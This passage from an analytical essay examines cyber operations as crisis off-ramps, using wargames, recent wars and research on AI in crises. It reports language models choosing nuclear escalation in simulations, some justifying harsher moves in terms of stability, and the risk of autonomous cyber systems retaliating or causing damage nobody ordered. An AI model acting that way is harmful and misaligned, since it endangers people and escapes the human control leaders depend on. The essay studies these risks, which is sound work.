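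However, the players were all American, and Schneider suggests that their country's superior conventional forces may explain much of their restraint. They may have seen little reason to start a cyber conflict when they could rely on economic or military power, and they could absorb an attack. A weaker state or a bolder leader might behave differently. In the sixth game, the head of the American team used cyberattacks early against domestic and military targets, preparing the way for the large conventional offensive that followed.

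### Access to the rival's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider and colleagues, tested what happens when players have a powerful cyber weapon. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally matched rival. In the first scenario, the rival had stirred up an uprising and taken over a border region. In the second, it had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario but did not play against an opponent.

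The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber exploit that could break into the rival's nuclear command system and block a launch, and whether the team's own system was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. They described both attacks as very likely to work, for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
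|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | not provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | not provided | 0% |

In the game, players who had only the vulnerability mostly said that it restrained them, although many theorists had expected a vulnerable state to use its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. Teams with an exploit took more risks, and only they used nuclear weapons, though probably fewer than ten teams did so. Vulnerability still carried risks, because some teams responded to it by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch or by automating the decision.

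Many players said they used the exploit because it was a "less escalatory option". They were applying the reasoning behind the off-ramp to about the most dangerous target available. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes, and four planned to attack without it. The teams that relied on the cyberattack alone arguably substituted it for bombing, but a rival that suddenly could not launch its missiles might well assume a nuclear attack was coming.

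The researchers deliberately made the exploit more effective than a real one would probably be, and it has little in common with an operation against a shipping database. The results are therefore a warning about one class of target, not cyber operations in general. Even so, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. In both sets of games, fear tended to restrain players and confidence made them bolder. An off-ramp depends on leaders who are confident enough to use a cyber operation early but not so confident that they use it to make an attack easier.

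### Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran, 2022–2026

Recent American governments have been much less reluctant than the players at the Naval War College. The wars since 2022 also provide a better test than was available when most of this research was published.

Russia used cyber operations against Ukraine alongside force, not in place of it. About an hour before the invasion, a cyberattack disabled a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Russia also used denial-of-service attacks and malware that wipes data. As Fischerkeller observes in Gambrill and Schroeder, Ukraine would have been foolish to interpret these attacks as a sign that Russia wanted to calm the conflict.

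The record between Russia and NATO is more encouraging. In March 2022, when a no-fly zone seemed too dangerous, Healey cited reports that Cyber Command teams were in place to interfere with Russian digital attacks and communications. That comes closer to substitution, since Washington could help through computer networks while keeping its aircraft out of the war. Healey put the chance that cyber conflict would escalate into a war between Russia and NATO at less than 10 percent. No such escalation has happened, which is consistent with that forecast.

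Cyber operations helped two American attacks succeed. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. According to officials quoted in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), a cyber operation against a military system connected to the sites helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at the American planes. In early 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Lawfare reports that cyber operations caused a blackout during the raid.

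The largest case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command among the "first movers". According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, he said that cyber operations prepared the ground for later phases of the attack and then continued alongside the strikes through the first 57 hours. Iran also used cyber operations during the war, including one that wiped data at Stryker, an American medical technology company, but CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* judged that such attacks were mostly symbolic and unlikely to change the war's course.

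In all of these cases a government had already decided to use force, so they cannot show how often a cyber operation has made force unnecessary, and they do not show that cyber operations turned a crisis into a war. But they probably change how a rival will interpret the next operation. The United States did not bomb Iran after its cyber operations of June 2019, but six years later it disrupted Iran's air defenses and then bombed the country. An Iranian commander whose air defenses fail in a future crisis would have good reason to expect airstrikes, even if Washington meant the operation as an off-ramp. According to Lawfare, cyber operations can make much difference only for a short time once a war begins, which is a reason to use them early, as the Escalation Inversion predicts.

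In the months after the fighting, cyber operations look more like a way to release pressure. When the two countries reached a preliminary peace deal in June, American officials expected Iranian hacking to continue (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*). In August, after cyberattacks on American water systems, Iran threatened more hacking if American strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes*). Later that month, the US Treasury sanctioned five Iranian hackers it tied to breaches of critical infrastructure, four of whom also faced criminal charges (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*). So Iran apparently had a way to continue the conflict without firing missiles, and the United States answered at least some of its hacking with legal and financial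 measures. But both countries had just fought a war and had other reasons not to resume it, so it is hard to say how much the cyber option contributed to their restraint.

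## Does AI make crises escalate faster, and would cyber off-ramps still work?

President Trump said he called off the airstrikes of June 2019 because a general told him how many people would die. Many analysts fear that AI will leave leaders less time to reconsider. That fear combines three claims that need different evidence: that automated systems will act faster than people can decide, that AI advisers will recommend escalation, and that leaders who are unsure what a rival's AI can do will respond more harshly.

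### Can machines outrun the people in charge?

Analysts often call rapid AI-driven escalation a "flash war". *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two scholars who worry about it. Paul Scharre has warned that algorithms could outpace human deliberation. James Johnson argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling that nuclear stability depends on.

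Jensen is skeptical of these warnings. He wrote *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) with Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They object that the warnings rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and they argue that better information about a rival could calm a crisis. They also expect an algorithm trained on past events to predict war only rarely, because wars are rare, and they doubt that any senior leader would hand every decision to a machine.

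Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sees the same lack of past cases as a danger. An AI system that watches for nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated ones, which makes mistakes more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. That system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to overrule it. Jensen's reassurance holds only if war is as rare in the training data as in history, and it may not be that rare in simulated data.

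Horowitz thinks AI will not necessarily make crises more dangerous. People tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later, so the risk will change over time. The risk also depends on whether a state is confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, because a confident state has less reason to automate its forces in dangerous ways. Horowitz adds that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

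### A cyber wargame adapted for AI

For their experiment, Jensen, Atalan and Macias adapted Corcyra, a tabletop game previously used to study cyber escalation, and ran it twice in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised Green, a nuclear-armed state whose treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

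Purple's moves followed a script that escalated whatever the players did:

- In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24, as in the cyber tabletop experiment, each rated from 1 to 6 for severity.
- In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's battle network to attack. A battle network is the linked sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons with which a military fights.
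- In the third, Purple launched conventional strikes on both countries, hitting Green's early-warning radars among other targets, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly on most measures. They used a similar mix of instruments, chose similar targets and saw a similar risk of nuclear escalation. Their first-round responses were also about equally severe on average, but were distributed differently. When players did not know Purple's AI capabilities, 60 percent of their responses were at level 3, which CSIS interprets as probing, compared with 36 percent when they did know. Players who knew chose the mildest signals more often (ten times versus four), partly because they expected Purple's AI to notice them. Uncertainty seems to have concentrated responses in the middle of the scale more than it made them more severe.

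The clearest difference came in the last round. Players who knew Purple's capabilities preferred limited strikes and talked about preserving an off-ramp. Those who did not know them chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, which they defended as "escalating to de-escalate".

This result weakly supports the claim about uncertainty. The 29 players discussed the crisis with the others in their room, so they supplied far fewer than 29 independent judgments, and one persuasive player could have swayed a whole group. The small sample also weakens the findings of no difference, because the game could easily have missed a real effect.

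CSIS goes further and says the results run counter to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The game can't show that, because Purple had AI in both groups, so there was no crisis without AI for comparison. The game also varied what players knew about AI, not how fast anything happened, so it doesn't test the flash-war claim. Finally, both states could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and according to Horowitz, AI is least dangerous under that condition.

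The second round fits poorly with the off-ramp argument. Players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities discussed using cyber operations, a possible off-ramp, against its forces, but preferred a physical strike. They wanted a quick, visible signal, and they thought a limited strike would show resolve without much risk of escalation. Valeriano and Jensen could reply that their theory is about the early part of a crisis, and by this point Purple had already killed four of Green's people. Even so, an off-ramp is supposed to work partly because it is not a public commitment, and these experienced players wanted the world to see what they had done.

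AI also gave players a new target. Those who knew Purple's capabilities considered slowing the crisis by confusing the software that helped its leaders analyze it. In the other group, some feared that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse. A cyber operation against a rival's AI might therefore slow a crisis or lead the rival to make a worse decision.

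### Do AI advisers recommend escalation?

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". But he adds that such systems already advise human strategists. Researchers have therefore tested language models' choices in simulated crises.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in games where a single model controlled eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Even in games that began without a conflict, only GPT-4 de-escalated much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that another team found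 similar behavior in 12 newer models.

Payne's own results are more alarming. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. That figure apparently counts every choice above a certain level of escalation, including two options that are only threats, so actual use may have been a little less common. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

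GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This gives some support to the worry about time pressure, but the deadline left the model just as much time to think. A losing side had a reason to gamble, however fast it made decisions, because it would lose for good at the deadline.

The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that such goals explain much of the escalation. In their own game, two nuclear-armed states had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The crisis did not become a war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The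 players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the setup matters. It tested eight models on single multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, although they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's. Even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on every turn would add up to only about 20 percent over 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with a deadline. Repeated opportunities therefore do not explain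 why GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in all of those games. The probable causes are its opponent, the scoring and the deadline.

The benchmark also shows that AI advice can be inconsistent. A model asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A leader who asked a model only once might get a recommendation that it would not repeat.

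Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, are not surprised that models escalate, because the published literature on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve and says much less about how to back down or accept defeat. They also argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. That is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as forecasts of war, but a weaker objection to using them to study what advice a model would give.

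Users can change that advice fairly easily. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the Rivera study with one small model. An instruction to consider de-escalation reduced the average escalation score by 57 percent, and lowering the randomness of the model's answers reduced it by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But League and Dawson's game suggests that instructions can also increase escalation, for example if a government tells its AI adviser to win rather than to avoid a war.

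An AI adviser's tone may not reveal that it is recommending escalation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four simulations, three of which were geopolitical crises with two rounds. The models chose more severe actions in the second round but still justified them in terms of stability and cooperation. The students' choices also became more severe, so the escalation was not unique to AI.

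These studies provide little evidence on whether a model would use a cyber operation in place of force. Payne's ladder and the nuclear benchmark had no cyber option. The models in the Rivera study could launch cyberattacks, but the study mainly measured overall escalation, not whether cyberattacks replaced force. League and Dawson allowed free moves but do not report whether any were cyber operations.

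The closest evidence comes from an earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some of the escalation questions offered only force or no force, while others added a middle option. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when there were two options, but mostly chose the middle one when there were three. This looks like substitution, but the middle category combined cyber operations with threats and shows of force, and the longer list could explain some of the shift, as in the 2019 survey. The benchmark also ranks cyber operations below the use of force because earlier research did. It therefore assumes part of the off-ramp argument, that a cyber operation is the milder choice.

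### What changes if AI runs the cyber operation?

None of these experiments had an AI system carry out a real cyber operation in a crisis, so any claim about how that would affect the off-ramp is an inference. AI systems are quickly getting better at breaking into computer networks, but a well-defended military network is presumably much harder to enter than a test network without active defenders.

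Valeriano and Jensen expect governments to respond mildly partly because they want to save their best tools. This reason for restraint would weaken if AI can keep finding new ways into a rival's networks. A leader would then find it easier to choose a cyber operation instead of an airstrike, but also easier to order a large cyber operation. Ways in would still be somewhat scarce, because defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and a government that attacks may still lose its access to the network.

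Faster preparation would probably help the off-ramp more. The Lonergans worry that cyber operations may not be ready in time, and the players in Jensen's AI game chose a physical strike partly because it was quick. An AI system that could prepare an operation in hours would give leaders a cyber option while they were still deciding. But besides getting into a network, officials need to know which system matters to the rival and what will happen when it fails.

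Speed could also change the race to strike first that Healey and Jervis describe. A government that can quickly regain lost access has less reason to use that access before losing it, but it has more reason to strike first if it expects a rival to break into its networks within hours. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and tests without active defenders cannot measure that.

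Most cyber operations are small in scale, and if the Lonergans are right that the limits of these operations explain much of the restraint so far, AI could weaken that restraint by removing those limits. A disabled shipping database is less reassuring if the rival thinks the attacker could disable a hundred more systems by evening than if it thinks the attacker could do little else. AI might make operations more precise by helping planners map a target and predict side effects, but a system that acts on its own could also cause damage that nobody ordered.

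The case for cyber off-ramps depends most on human control, because an off-ramp is a choice that a leader makes. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover cyber operations. Cyber exchanges have stayed short largely because most victims did not respond in cyberspace. A system that retaliated automatically could end that restraint without any official deciding to escalate. The result would be a flash war, confined to cyberspace at least at first.

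Automation would also make the signal harder to read. In Payne's games, accidents sometimes turned a player's choice into a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident. A government would be in the same position if its AI system did more damage than the government intended. It could explain the accident only by admitting to an operation it had chosen partly because it was deniable.
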